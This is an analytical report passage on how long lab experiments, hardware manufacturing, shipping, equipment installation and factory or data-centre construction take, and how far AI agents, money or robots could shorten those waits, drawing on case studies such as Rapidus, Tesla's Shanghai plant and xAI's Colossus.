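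Relying on a bad marker can do more harm than waiting for a long study. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial followed patients for longer, those taking either of two of the drugs died at a higher rate than those taking a placebo. Finding out whether a marker can be trusted therefore takes at least one long study, and the result may not hold for a drug that works differently.

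Prediction can replace some experiments and make others more productive. Singh and colleagues used two computer models to choose the first 180 variants of each enzyme before they had any measurements of their own. More than half performed better than the original enzyme. For one enzyme, both models also gave a high rank to a change that an earlier laboratory study had identified as the best, reproducing part of that study's result without its experiments. Prediction was much less successful in SAMPLE, where the software tested seven proteins containing computer-designed pieces and only two worked at all. Rapp and colleagues suspect that the designs changed too much at once. Newer design software may do better, but in both projects the team learned which predictions were right only by making the proteins.

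### Which waits remain, and what data would help

Robots have shortened the delays caused by nights, weekends and busy staff, and cell-free methods have removed the need to grow cells in some rounds. Deliveries and breakdowns still delay automated laboratories, and neither robots nor software have made human cells divide faster or mice age sooner. A team's next improvement should depend on which of these delays takes up the most time in its project. For SAMPLE, doubling the speed of every laboratory step would have saved about four days over 20 rounds, while keeping a spare stock of the delayed supplies could have saved up to two and a half months.

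For most projects, outsiders can't tell which kind of wait takes the most time, because teams publish the number of rounds and the final result but rarely a full timetable. A useful record would include six timestamps for every plate or batch: when the design was finished, when all materials were on hand, when the robots started, when the reaction was due to end, when it actually ended, and when the software received the results. The gaps between these timestamps would show how much time went to thinking, supply, queues and the physical process. The timestamps would also show how much of each round was on the critical path and how much ran alongside other work.

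Ginkgo's system already recorded some of this information. From Step 3 onward, it gave GPT-5 each plate's actual incubation time, because this could differ from the planned 20 hours. If a full record showed that 12 days of a 20-day round were spent waiting for fresh lysate, a larger frozen stock would shorten the next project more than a better model would. If the plates had instead spent those 12 days waiting for an incubator, the laboratory should buy more incubators or ask GPT-5 for fewer plates.

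A fair measure of the speed-up would also need a comparison group. Researchers could give the same goal, robots and supplies to a language model, a conventional optimisation program and a team of experts, and record how many days each took to reach a set target. They would need to repeat the comparison several times, since SAMPLE's identical copies differed by ten rounds by chance alone.

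## How long it takes to make, ship and install hardware

After an agent finishes a hardware design, it still has to wait for people or machines to make the object, deliver it and get it running. Money and planning could shorten this wait more for some objects than for others. The table gives rough figures for ordinary orders of three very different objects.

| Object | Time in production | Time in queues | Shipping |
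|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit board or machined part | Hours to a day | Days to two weeks | 1 to 5 days |
| Wafer of advanced chips | 18 to 45 days | 45 to 72 days | A few days by air |
| Large power transformer | 6 to 13 weeks | About two years | Weeks |

### Circuit boards and machined parts

A simple circuit board has a layer of copper on each side of a fibreglass sheet. The factory drills holes, plates them with copper, etches the wiring pattern, bakes on a protective coating and tests the connections. Plating and baking each take an hour or two and most other steps take minutes, so a board takes roughly a working day to make. A machine then places the components, and the board spends about five minutes in an oven that melts the solder. Many suppliers will make a bare board in 24 hours for an extra fee. Their standard service takes up to a week, plus several days if they also fit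 the components.

Machined parts are similar. The bracket in the first section took three hours to cut and twelve days to arrive. Online machine shops commonly quote one to two weeks, and some will deliver a simple part within three days at a higher price. Finishing can add more days than cutting does. Anodising, which gives aluminium a hard surface, takes about an hour in a tank, but it often adds several days because the workshop sends the part to another company and back.

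For circuit boards, the components are often more likely to cause delays than the board itself. A distributor can deliver a stocked component overnight, but one that has sold out may take months. A fast agent has an advantage here because it can check the stock of every component and find alternatives before it finishes the design.

### Why a wafer takes three months

Factories make computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens or hundreds of chips. An advanced wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article written before the 7-nanometre generation of chips arrived.

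The factory builds each chip upwards in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a template called a mask, etch away what isn't needed and clean the wafer. The transistors come first, and the copper wiring that connects them goes on top. Each layer is built on the one below, so the layers must be made in order and each one adds to the total time. More machines let a factory make more wafers, but they can't work on two layers of the same wafer at once.

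Chip makers measure production time in days per mask layer. The average was 1 to 1.5 days, and the best factories took 0.8. Semiconductor Engineering expected a 7-nanometre chip to have 80 to 85 layers and to take about as many days, which is close to the 90 days that Binder gives for advanced chips today.

A fast exposure machine can process 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds. But wafers travel in lots of 25, and no wafer leaves a machine until the whole lot has gone through. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, gives the example of a machine that needs one minute per wafer but keeps the lot for 45 minutes. The lot then waits for the next machine, and these waits make up the largest part of the 90 days.

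A rule called Little's law relates the total time to the number of lots in the factory:

average time in the factory = lots in progress / lots started per month

A factory that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in progress takes three months to finish each one. To finish each lot sooner at the same output, it needs fewer lots waiting.

Companies keep their exact figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate how much of the time is processing. On the SemiWiki forum, jms_embedded estimates 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer, using published ratios of total time to processing time that range from 3 to 5. A reader's comment under the Semiconductor Engineering article says that a lower ratio, 2 to 3, is a common target. Ratios from 2 to 5 imply that a 90-day total includes 18 to 45 days of processing. Binder's threefold speed-up for chips would cut the total to 30 days, which a factory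 might reach just by removing most of the queues.

EmbeddedRelated, a site for engineers, points out that factories could already do this by making fewer chips. But some exposure machines cost more than $100 million, so few owners want them idle.

A customer in a hurry can instead pay for a *hot lot*, which goes to the front of the queue at each machine. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese chip maker, aims to finish hot lots in 15 days and ordinary lots in 50, compared with a typical 120 for ordinary lots of 2-nanometre chips. The company doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027. By the ratios above, processing takes up 24 to 60 of the typical 120 days, so Rapidus would have to shorten the processing as well as skip the queues to reach 15.

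It intends to do so by handling wafers one at a time, even in steps where other factories load a large batch into one machine. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus include a simulation from 2000 in which this cut the total time by 40%, or by 60% when the lots were also reduced from 25 wafers to 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some machines produce fewer wafers per hour this way, and the chips may cost more. Tom's Hardware also warns that production could take longer. That could be true even if Rapidus delivers the speed it promises, because a small urgent lot may finish sooner while an order for thousands of wafers takes longer.

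After a design error, the team may have to wait most of this time again, because the factory can't correct a layer in the middle of a finished wafer. A new mask takes about nine and a half days, by the older article's estimate for 7-nanometre chips. With 90 days for the wafers and two weeks each for packaging and testing, the team gets test results for the corrected chip more than four months after correcting the design. Most chip teams in the Siemens EDA survey had to repeat the process at least once.

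A team can prepare for some errors by asking the factory to hold back a few wafers before the wiring goes on. If the fault is in the wiring, the factory changes only the upper masks and continues with the wafers it held back. If those wafers are halfway through the process, this saves about 45 days. Holding wafers back doesn't help if the fault is in the transistors.

### Transformers and turbines

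Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to towns. The biggest weigh up to 400 tons and are about the size of a two-storey house, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* (2025) describes the main steps, in which workers assemble a core from thin sheets of special steel, wind coils of insulated metal around it and add paper insulation. They dry the unit in a vacuum oven, lower it into a steel tank, fill the tank with oil and test it at high voltage. They can't skip the drying, because the insulation holds 8 to 10% moisture by weight at room temperature, according to the manufacturer Virginia Transformer, and moisture makes it weaker and less durable.

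Binder estimated that all this work would take about three months. Taishan Transformer, another manufacturer, gives 6 to 10 weeks, including design, depending on the transformer's rating.

Buyers wait far longer for a transformer than the three months it takes to manufacture. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that lead times have risen from about six months to more than two years over four years, and pv magazine (2026) gives up to four years for high-capacity units. Even allowing three months for manufacturing and half a year for drawings, approvals and transport, an order with a 128-week lead time would spend about 20 months in the queue.

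Keeping finished transformers in stock would help more if they were interchangeable. But manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to Pereira (2026) in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, so a spare built for one site often won't suit another. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University suggest more standardized designs, among other remedies, in the study Tuddenham describes.

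Large gas turbines, which drive generators in power stations, now take about five years to arrive, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations and was quoting delivery in 2031, but had shipped only three gigawatts in the latest quarter. At that pace the backlog would last almost ten years, so the company would have to roughly double its shipments to deliver everything by the end of 2031.

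### Whether an agent could skip the queue

An agent with enough money could probably get a transformer sooner than most buyers. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium. He says utilities already have to outbid data centre developers who will pay extra for speed (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

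Buyers also reserve production slots before they know exactly what they need. Some pay extra for a slot before choosing a site, according to pv magazine. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. Ordering early lets the rest of the project go ahead during the wait, though it doesn't shorten the queue. An agent could do the same if it had the money and was willing to risk buying a turbine it might not need.

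Buyers may save as much time by shopping around as by paying a premium. While GE Vernova was quoting 2031, Siemens Energy had sold all its turbine capacity only until its 2028 financial year. However, S&P Global reported in June 2026 that Siemens Energy's slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, according to Developments Today's *A core piece of the power buildout is entering a supply squeeze*, so several could arrive years before one large turbine. Some buyers refurbish old transformers while they wait for new ones.

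Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no transformer shortage. Tarver claims to be able to deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and blames the long waits on utilities that buy only from familiar suppliers. A broker has an obvious interest in saying this, and Power Magazine notes that the claim is hard to verify. But an agent could easily test it by asking every manufacturer in the world for a quote. If Tarver is right, part of the 128 weeks comes from purchasing rules and habits rather than factories.

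Money and influence don't always get buyers their equipment sooner. Jon Billow's company installs electrical equipment in data centres and on US Navy and Coast Guard ships. In Audible's podcast episode *The AI Buildout Has a Physical Speed Limit*, he says that even the US government has trouble getting equipment for its ships because it waits in the same queue as the big data centre companies.

Buyers could not all skip the queue. The Johns Hopkins study projects that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years. Higher bids would only change which buyers go without. Shortening the wait for everyone requires more factories and materials, which also take time to add. Siemens Energy expects its new plant in North Carolina to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open one in Virginia in 2028. Only one mill in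 the United States makes the special steel for transformer cores.

### Air, sea, rail and road

Part of shipping time is also waiting. The table shows times for a shipment from a factory near Shanghai to a customer near Hamburg. The travel times are distance divided by ordinary speed: about 9,000 kilometres at 850 kilometres an hour by air, 11,000 kilometres at 65 by road or 50 by rail, and 10,800 nautical miles at 16 knots by sea through the Suez Canal. The other times are rough allowances for collection, loading, waiting for a departure, stops, borders, customs and local delivery.

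| Mode | Travel | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Half a day | 3 to 6 days | 3.5 to 6.5 days |
| Road | 7 days | 8 to 11 days | 15 to 18 days |
| Rail | 9 days | 9 to 14 days | 18 to 23 days |
| Sea | 28 days | 10 to 15 days | 38 to 43 days |

Travel takes up about a tenth of the delivery time by air and about two-thirds by sea. A plane that flew twice as fast would save only five hours, while a courier who collects the parts at once and puts them on the next flight could save days. An agent can also help by preparing the customs papers before the factory has finished the goods. Sea voyages take about nine days longer when ships go around Africa to avoid the Red Sea. On the road, a second driver can remove most of the overnight stops but not the queue at the border.

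Circuit boards and chips suit air freight because they are light relative to their value. No cargo plane in service can lift a 400-ton transformer, so it has to travel by ship, barge, special railway wagon or very slow truck. AVEVA shows a 174-tonne transformer passing through an English town with a police escort. Building the transformer in the country where it will be used would avoid the sea voyage, but somebody would still have to check the roads and bridges and move it slowly.

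### Installing a machine and getting it to work

A machine may not do useful work until months after it is delivered. Rapidus published the dates for its first factory, in Hokkaido. Its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest patterns on a wafer, arrived in December 2024. According to Converge Digest (2025), the first test exposures followed in April 2025, the first lot of wafers entered the factory in June, and Rapidus had working transistors by 10 July. Fierce Sensors' *Rapidus rising* puts the gap between delivery and first exposure at about three months.

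During those months, technicians assemble a machine that arrives in dozens of containers. They connect it to power, cooling water and gas, pump the air out of it and align its mirrors. Robots might speed up the lifting and connecting. But technicians also have to wait for the vacuum and temperature to settle before they can trust a measurement, and adding workers or robots doesn't shorten that wait.

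Rapidus made its first transistors only 12 days after starting its first lot, presumably because a test transistor needs far fewer layers than a finished chip. It planned mass production for 2027, at least 17 months after the first working transistors.

A new chip factory needs time partly to improve its yield, the share of chips that work. Established types of chip used to take three to six months to go from a finished design to a commercial yield, and advanced ones now take about a year, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. Engineers can't find the right settings by calculation alone, because hundreds of steps affect one another and two machines of the same model behave slightly differently. A film that is slightly too thick may go unnoticed until an electrical test many steps later. Engineers then have to trace the fault, change a setting and run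 more wafers to see whether the change worked or caused other problems.

If each run takes 90 days, engineers can complete four in sequence in a year. They can complete seven if each takes 50 days, and 24 if each takes 15. Engineers can learn faster from short runs that cover only a few steps, but these runs miss faults that appear only in the finished chip.

Rapidus had to tune its process for production in Hokkaido even though its engineers had learned it from IBM, which developed it in New York. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that the company sent more than 150 engineers to New York, and that about 80 of them later went to Hokkaido to transfer and tune the process.

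Processing wafers one at a time may reduce the number of runs. When a furnace heats a whole batch, every wafer gets the same treatment, so engineers learn about only one setting. If a machine treats 25 wafers separately, they can try 25 settings in one run. Rapidus also feeds data from each wafer into AI models, and hopes to get back to a commercial yield in three to six months. Better analysis could reduce serial depth in this way, but that recovery time remains a target until the factory has produced chips in volume.

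Transformers need less tuning because the manufacturer tests them before delivery. Manufacturers usually ship the largest ones without oil. On site, a crew typically spends a few weeks refitting the outer parts, drawing a vacuum, refilling the tank and letting the oil stand before switching on the power.

### Two revisions and five

Suppose a team needs two versions of a new device, because tests on the first will show what to correct in the second. The table compares how long ordinary orders and the fastest realistic orders take for two versions and for five. It excludes the time needed to correct the design.

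| Object | Two versions, ordinary | Two versions, fastest | Five versions, ordinary | Five versions, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 4 weeks | 8 days | 10 weeks | 20 days |
| Advanced chip | 9 months | 4.5 months | 22 months | 11 months |
| Large transformer | 5 years | 8 months | 13 years | 17 months |

Each version of a circuit board takes at least four days, with one day each for making the board, fitting the components, delivery and testing. An ordinary order takes two weeks.

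An ordinary chip takes 131 days per version: 10 for the masks, 90 for the wafers, 14 for packaging, 3 for delivery and 14 for tests. The minimum is 68 days, if a hot lot (a batch of wafers given priority) takes 45 days and the team can cut packaging, delivery and tests to 13 days in total. If Rapidus achieves its 15-day lots and the other steps take no longer than in the 68-day case, five successive versions would take just over six months.

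In the ordinary case, the team joins a 128-week queue for each version of the transformer and then spends four weeks installing it. In the fastest case, the team has reserved a slot for each version in advance and tests every version at the factory. Each version then takes 13 weeks, and only the last needs another seven weeks for transport and installation.

A fast agent makes the most difference to the circuit board. Five versions require four corrections, which add four weeks if people take a week for each. The fastest board project would then take 48 days, compared with 20 if an agent corrected the design in minutes, so the agent would make it 2.4 times as fast. The same four weeks would lengthen the fastest transformer project by only about 6%. Chips fall in between, although a corrected chip design also needs simulations that may take days or weeks.

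Spending more helps most with the transformer, because most of its wait is a queue. Money can't make the insulation dry instantly or let a factory build a wafer's upper layers before its lower ones. Keeping steel, electronic components and half-finished wafers in stock removes the wait for them, but the new transformer, circuit board or chip still has to be made. A factory next door would save a day per version of the circuit board, cutting five versions from 20 days to 15. For the chip, it would save only five days out of 340.

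The team can also order several variants at once. Five slightly different circuit boards cost little more than one and arrive on the same day, and a chip maker can put several variants on the same wafer. This saves a round if one of the variants avoids the fault, but not if they all share it.

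## How long construction takes at its fastest

A large machine also needs a building. If no suitable one exists, constructing one can easily take longer than delivering and installing the machine. A few real projects have come close to the three to six months that Binder guesses robot crews would need to build a factory, but several of them started with much already in place.

### What has to wait for what

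Crews put up an industrial building in a fairly fixed order. They clear and level the ground, pour the foundations, bolt a steel frame to them and enclose it with a roof and walls (the envelope). Then they install services, such as power, cooling, water and data cables, followed by the equipment. Finally, they test everything together. The durations below are invented, but the order is typical.

| Step | What it has to wait for | Weeks of work | Weeks on the calendar |
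|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Access to the site | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Foundations | Level ground in that part of the site | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Frame | Hardened foundations in that part | 10 | 7 to 16 |
| Envelope | The frame in that part | 8 | 11 to 18 |
| Services | A roof overhead | 16 | 15 to 30 |
| Equipment | A finished floor, power and cooling | 10 | 23 to 32 |
| Testing | Everything above | 8 | 33 to 40 |

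The steps would take 66 weeks if done one after another. Overlapping them cuts the total to 40 weeks, because one crew can raise the frame at one end of the site while another crew pours foundations at the other end.

If the crews worked 150 hours a week instead of 50, the building would take 16 weeks instead of 40, which is near the bottom of Binder's range. This assumes that four of the 40 weeks are waits that labour can't shorten, such as hardening concrete and long test runs, and that the other 36 shrink to 12. It also assumes that night crews work as fast as day crews and never run out of materials.

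### How long concrete takes

The 28-day curing time often quoted for concrete comes from a quality test. Technicians fill small moulds from the batch that goes into the building, keep the samples moist at about 20 °C for 28 days, and then crush them to check that the concrete is as strong as the design requires. Concrete can carry a good part of its load long before 28 days, and it keeps getting stronger afterwards.

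The American Concrete Institute has a standard formula for concrete that stays moist at room temperature:

strength after t days / strength after 28 days = t / (a + b × t)

For ordinary cement, a is 4 and b is 0.85. For fast-hardening cement, they are 2.3 and 0.92.

| Age | Ordinary cement | Fast-hardening cement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 21% | 31% |
| 3 days | 46% | 59% |
| 7 days | 70% | 80% |
| 14 days | 88% | 92% |
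| 28 days | 100% | 100% |

US safety rules let a crew start erecting steel once the concrete in the footings reaches 75% of its intended strength, or is strong enough to carry the loads. By the formula, concrete takes a little over eight days to reach 75% with ordinary cement and between five and six days with fast-hardening cement.

A builder can also save time by ordering stronger concrete than the design needs. If a slab has to reach 25 megapascals (the usual unit of concrete strength), a mix designed for exactly that takes 28 days, while one designed for 40 takes just over five. Concrete also hardens faster when it is warm. A common rule estimates how far it has hardened by multiplying the time by the number of degrees above −10 °C, so a week at 20 °C counts the same as three and a half days at 50 °C or two weeks at 5 °C. Too much heat can crack the concrete or reduce its final strength.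 Road crews use special cements that can carry traffic within hours, but these cost more and leave little time to spread and level a large slab.

Precast parts harden in a factory before the crew needs them. A crane sets them in place, and the crew only has to wait for the grout in the joints to harden. Foundations are harder to prefabricate because they have to fit the ground.

Concrete therefore explains little of the one to two years that a factory takes. Drying can be slower than hardening, and a thick floor may need months to dry enough for a moisture-sensitive coating, unless the builder uses a drier mix or a sealant. Bad weather can also add more time than hardening does. At a data centre in Denton, Texas, rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete, which delayed construction by about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific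 AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). The completion date slipped by several months.

### Tesla's factories in Shanghai

Binder's example of a six-month build is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. But Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* counts 168 *working* days from permits to a finished plant, which is nearly eight months of five-day weeks. Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives the same number and ends the count at the final electrical work.

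Other dates fit the longer reading. According to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, the city's permit let work begin after 29 December 2018. Counting 168 weekdays from that date leads to late August 2019. The car site InsideEVs reported that Tesla received acceptance certificates on 19 August and 16 September. Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021) puts completion a little earlier, in July.

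Tesla did some of the work before the count began. It had scheduled the land purchase and initial design for the last quarter of 2018, and the public consultation on environmental effects opened that October. Site preparation started in December, according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed*. The building was also finished before the factory began operating. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) dates the start of operation to January 2020, a year after groundbreaking.

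Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries, began operating nine months after groundbreaking in May 2024. It is a much smaller investment, but its speed suggests the first result was not just luck. Tesla's factory near Berlin took longer, about 25 months from site clearing to opening in March 2022, and its Texas factory took about 21 months. German regulators gave final approval only in the month the Berlin factory opened, so not all of the difference was due to physical work.

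### The data centre in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to 24 April 2024. By 2 September, 131 days later, the site was running the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 139 megawatts, so xAI probably counts its 122 days from early May.

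Neither count includes the time spent constructing the building, which was a vacant Electrolux appliance factory. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that a holding company bought it in December 2023 and that its floors could already carry server racks. In NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, Musk says a new data centre would have taken 18 to 24 months, so the company looked for an empty factory. In the invented schedule above, starting with a finished shell would cut the project from 40 weeks to 26, even if every remaining task took just as long.

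The permanent power supply also came later. At first, the local grid could provide only a small part of the power the chips needed, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. The site's 150-megawatt substation connected to the main grid in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

NVIDIA reports that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, though it may have begun before the last rack arrived. So most of the 122 days went on getting the building, power and cooling ready. xAI also advertises that it doubled the number of chips in 92 days. But its own timeline puts the doubled cluster 276 days after groundbreaking, 62 days more than the two periods combined, so the 92-day count must have started after a gap.

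A chart from the investment firm BOND compares the 122 days with the 234 days an average American house takes to build. The chart mentions the Electrolux factory, but it still compares fitting out an old building with putting up a new one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for a data centre. Starting with an existing building doesn't guarantee speed, either. Epoch AI reports that the owner at the Denton site has scheduled nine months to turn one building, about a thirtieth the size of the Memphis factory, into a data hall.

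### Buildings made of modules

In 2015 the Chinese company Broad Sustainable Building finished a 57-storey tower in Changsha after 19 days of assembly, split into two periods by a long pause. The 19 days exclude the pause, the foundation work, and the four and a half months a factory spent making the tower's 2,736 modules. Assembly and factory time together come to about five months. If the company kept modules in stock, it could put up a second identical tower much sooner after the order, but few customers want to pay for a tower's worth of parts before they have a site.

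The tower contains homes and offices, which need far less power and cooling than a factory or data centre. Power and cooling equipment can be prefabricated too. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, describes modules made by the data centre developer Crusoe. Each is the size of a shipping container, supplies about a megawatt and arrives with power, cooling and server racks installed. Crusoe can deploy them in as little as three months. A gigawatt site would need about a thousand modules, and the newsletter predicts that sites of that size will still need a solid building around the machines.

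### Chip factories

Chip factories take longer because much of the work happens inside the building's shell. The floor must barely vibrate, the air must be almost free of dust, and hundreds of machines need very pure water and gases. Crews have to finish and clean a room before they can bring in the most sensitive machines.

In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey compared factories built between 1990 and 2020. In Japan, production began an average of 584 days after construction started, compared with 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. These countries built different mixes of factories, so the gaps don't measure their builders' skill.

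| Factory | Construction began | End point | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | September 2023 | First test exposures, April 2025 | 19 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | Opening, February 2024 | 22 |
| | | Volume production, December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC, Arizona, United States | April 2021 | Volume production, late 2024 | About 43 |

In each case the company had chosen its site and planned the factory before construction began, yet all three factories took far longer than six months. Crews in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and the factory still took 22 months to open and another ten to reach volume production. TSMC blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, which robots might have eased.

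### Data centres of a gigawatt

The best current evidence on fast construction comes from giant data centres, because their owners are in a hurry and can pay for speed. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite pictures, permits and company statements. It publishes the power available to each site's computers and estimates that the site's total power is 20 to 50% higher. The last column of the table shows when each site's total power passed one gigawatt, estimated from that range.

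| Site | Land clearing | First computers running | One gigawatt in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025, after 8 months | April to June 2026, after 13 to 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025, after 16 months | By March 2026, after 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025, after 16 months | About November 2026, after 29 months |

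Colossus 2 was the fastest, and it too began with an existing building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counts from 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse. The company also acquired a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. By 22 August, xAI had cooling equipment for about 200 megawatts on site. The article puts this at six months, compared with 15 for Abilene. The first full cluster did not come online until around mid-October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

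Abilene is the most useful case for judging Binder's estimate, because people there already worked the way he expects robots to. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked 24 hours a day and finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. That count starts with vertical construction in September 2024, so it leaves out more than three months of site preparation. The site also already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* finds that only the first building was fully running in September 2025, and that the second followed in December.

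The later buildings took no less time to build, although the crews had done the same work before. Crusoe started the third and fourth in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating in late May 2026, while Cleanview still counted them as offline in June. In April, Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

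At New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, work on 18 buildings overlapped. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the first seven had roofs by about January 2025, some 11 months after land clearing. How long the work inside took is less clear. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, provided that power and cooling are visible. Dates calculated that way aren't evidence that fitting out a data centre takes five months.

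Less famous sites can be slower. At another campus in Epoch AI's records, the first five buildings took more than 20 months from land clearing, and no others opened in the following year. Even the leading sites have missed forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt in February 2026 and Abilene in July, so on the estimates above both were at least two months late.

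### What held them up

A 2026 satellite study found likely delays at 40% of AI data centre sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*. Construction executives complained of a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, but the companies in charge said they were on schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* also lists permits, local opposition, power and equipment as causes of delay.

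Another widely repeated figure is that half of the data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. It is a poor guide to construction speed because, according to SemiAnalysis, almost all of the projects behind it had never started construction, and many had no financing or equipment orders.

The causes of delay at real sites differ in how much a faster crew could do about them.

| Cause | Example | Could faster building crews help? |
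|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wind and rain stopped concrete work in Denton | Partly, by making up lost time |
| Scarce trades | Too few electricians and pipe fitters | Yes, if robots can do the work |
| Grid connection | Waits in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven | Only with new lines and substations |
| Permits | New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a planned data centre | No |
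| Faults after opening | Power and cooling problems shut Abilene down for days at a time | Only with the repairs |

Getting a grid connection involves studies, queues and physical work, which often includes a long wait for a transformer. Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own power plants. Texas approved Crusoe's permit for a plant in Abilene six days after the company applied. Amazon's site in Indiana still reached a gigawatt first, using the ordinary grid.

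Colossus 2 was built quickly partly because Mississippi let xAI run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that the company was operating turbines illegally, according to Cleanview. Communities can also be hostile even when permits come quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that the planned site at Lordstown, Ohio, can reuse an old factory's substation, but that the town has banned future data centres.

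Construction goes faster when developers secure power and equipment contracts in advance. A market report quoted in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) found that developers who had done so were adding capacity rapidly.

### Whether three to six months is realistic

Binder's range covers only the structure, and he counts commissioning separately, so the 16 months at Abilene and the 32 at Kumamoto are only partly comparable. The closest comparison is the Shanghai car factory, which took nearly eight months. If its crews rested at weekends, working every day would have cut the same 168 days of work to five and a half months, which is inside his range. But the count of working days may be only a calendar convention that doesn't show when the crews worked. If they already worked nights and weekends, robots could finish sooner only by doing more per hour.

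Abilene suggests that the second problem is real. Its crews worked around the clock, and the above-ground work still took 12 months, including equipment. Cutting that to six months would require doubling the work done per hour, through more prefabrication, better coordination or faster installation. Robots that only replaced the night shift wouldn't achieve this. Six months looks achievable for a simple factory shell if the builders are methodical and have the design, permits and materials ready before they start. None of these projects built a large factory on bare ground in three months.

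Records are also a selected sample, because people write about the fastest projects. Suppose 200 companies build similar factories, the typical one takes 15 months, and two-thirds take between about 11 and 21 months. The fastest would then take around six months through ordinary variation alone. Tesla and xAI each managed a second fast build, which is evidence of real skill. But they also chose favourable sites, and published build times tend to start after work has begun and stop before it is finished.

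Matching these records would be even harder for many projects at once. xAI relied on rented gas turbines, and by September 2025 it was using about 400 of the 600 megawatts in one supplier's fleet, so a second company with the same plan would have found most of that fleet taken. The supply of empty factories with strong floors and a nearby power line is also limited.

Labour also limits construction speed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that 100 gigawatts would take 417,000 workers, based on the more than 5,000 at Abilene, a 1.2-gigawatt site. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in all. Doubling each crew wouldn't worsen the labour shortage if it halved construction time, because only half as many projects would be in progress at once. But people crowded into one building get in each other's way, so a doubled crew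 usually takes more than half the time. Robots could add to the workforce if they can do the work of electricians and pipe fitters.

### Which project records would settle it

Researchers would need a full set of dates for ordinary projects as well as famous ones, ideally every large factory and data centre that received a building permit in a given year. For each project, the useful dates are land purchase, permit, first ground work, first concrete, finished frame, finished roof, permanent power, first and last equipment, passed tests and first output. The builder would also have to record crews' weekly hours and the reason for each stoppage.

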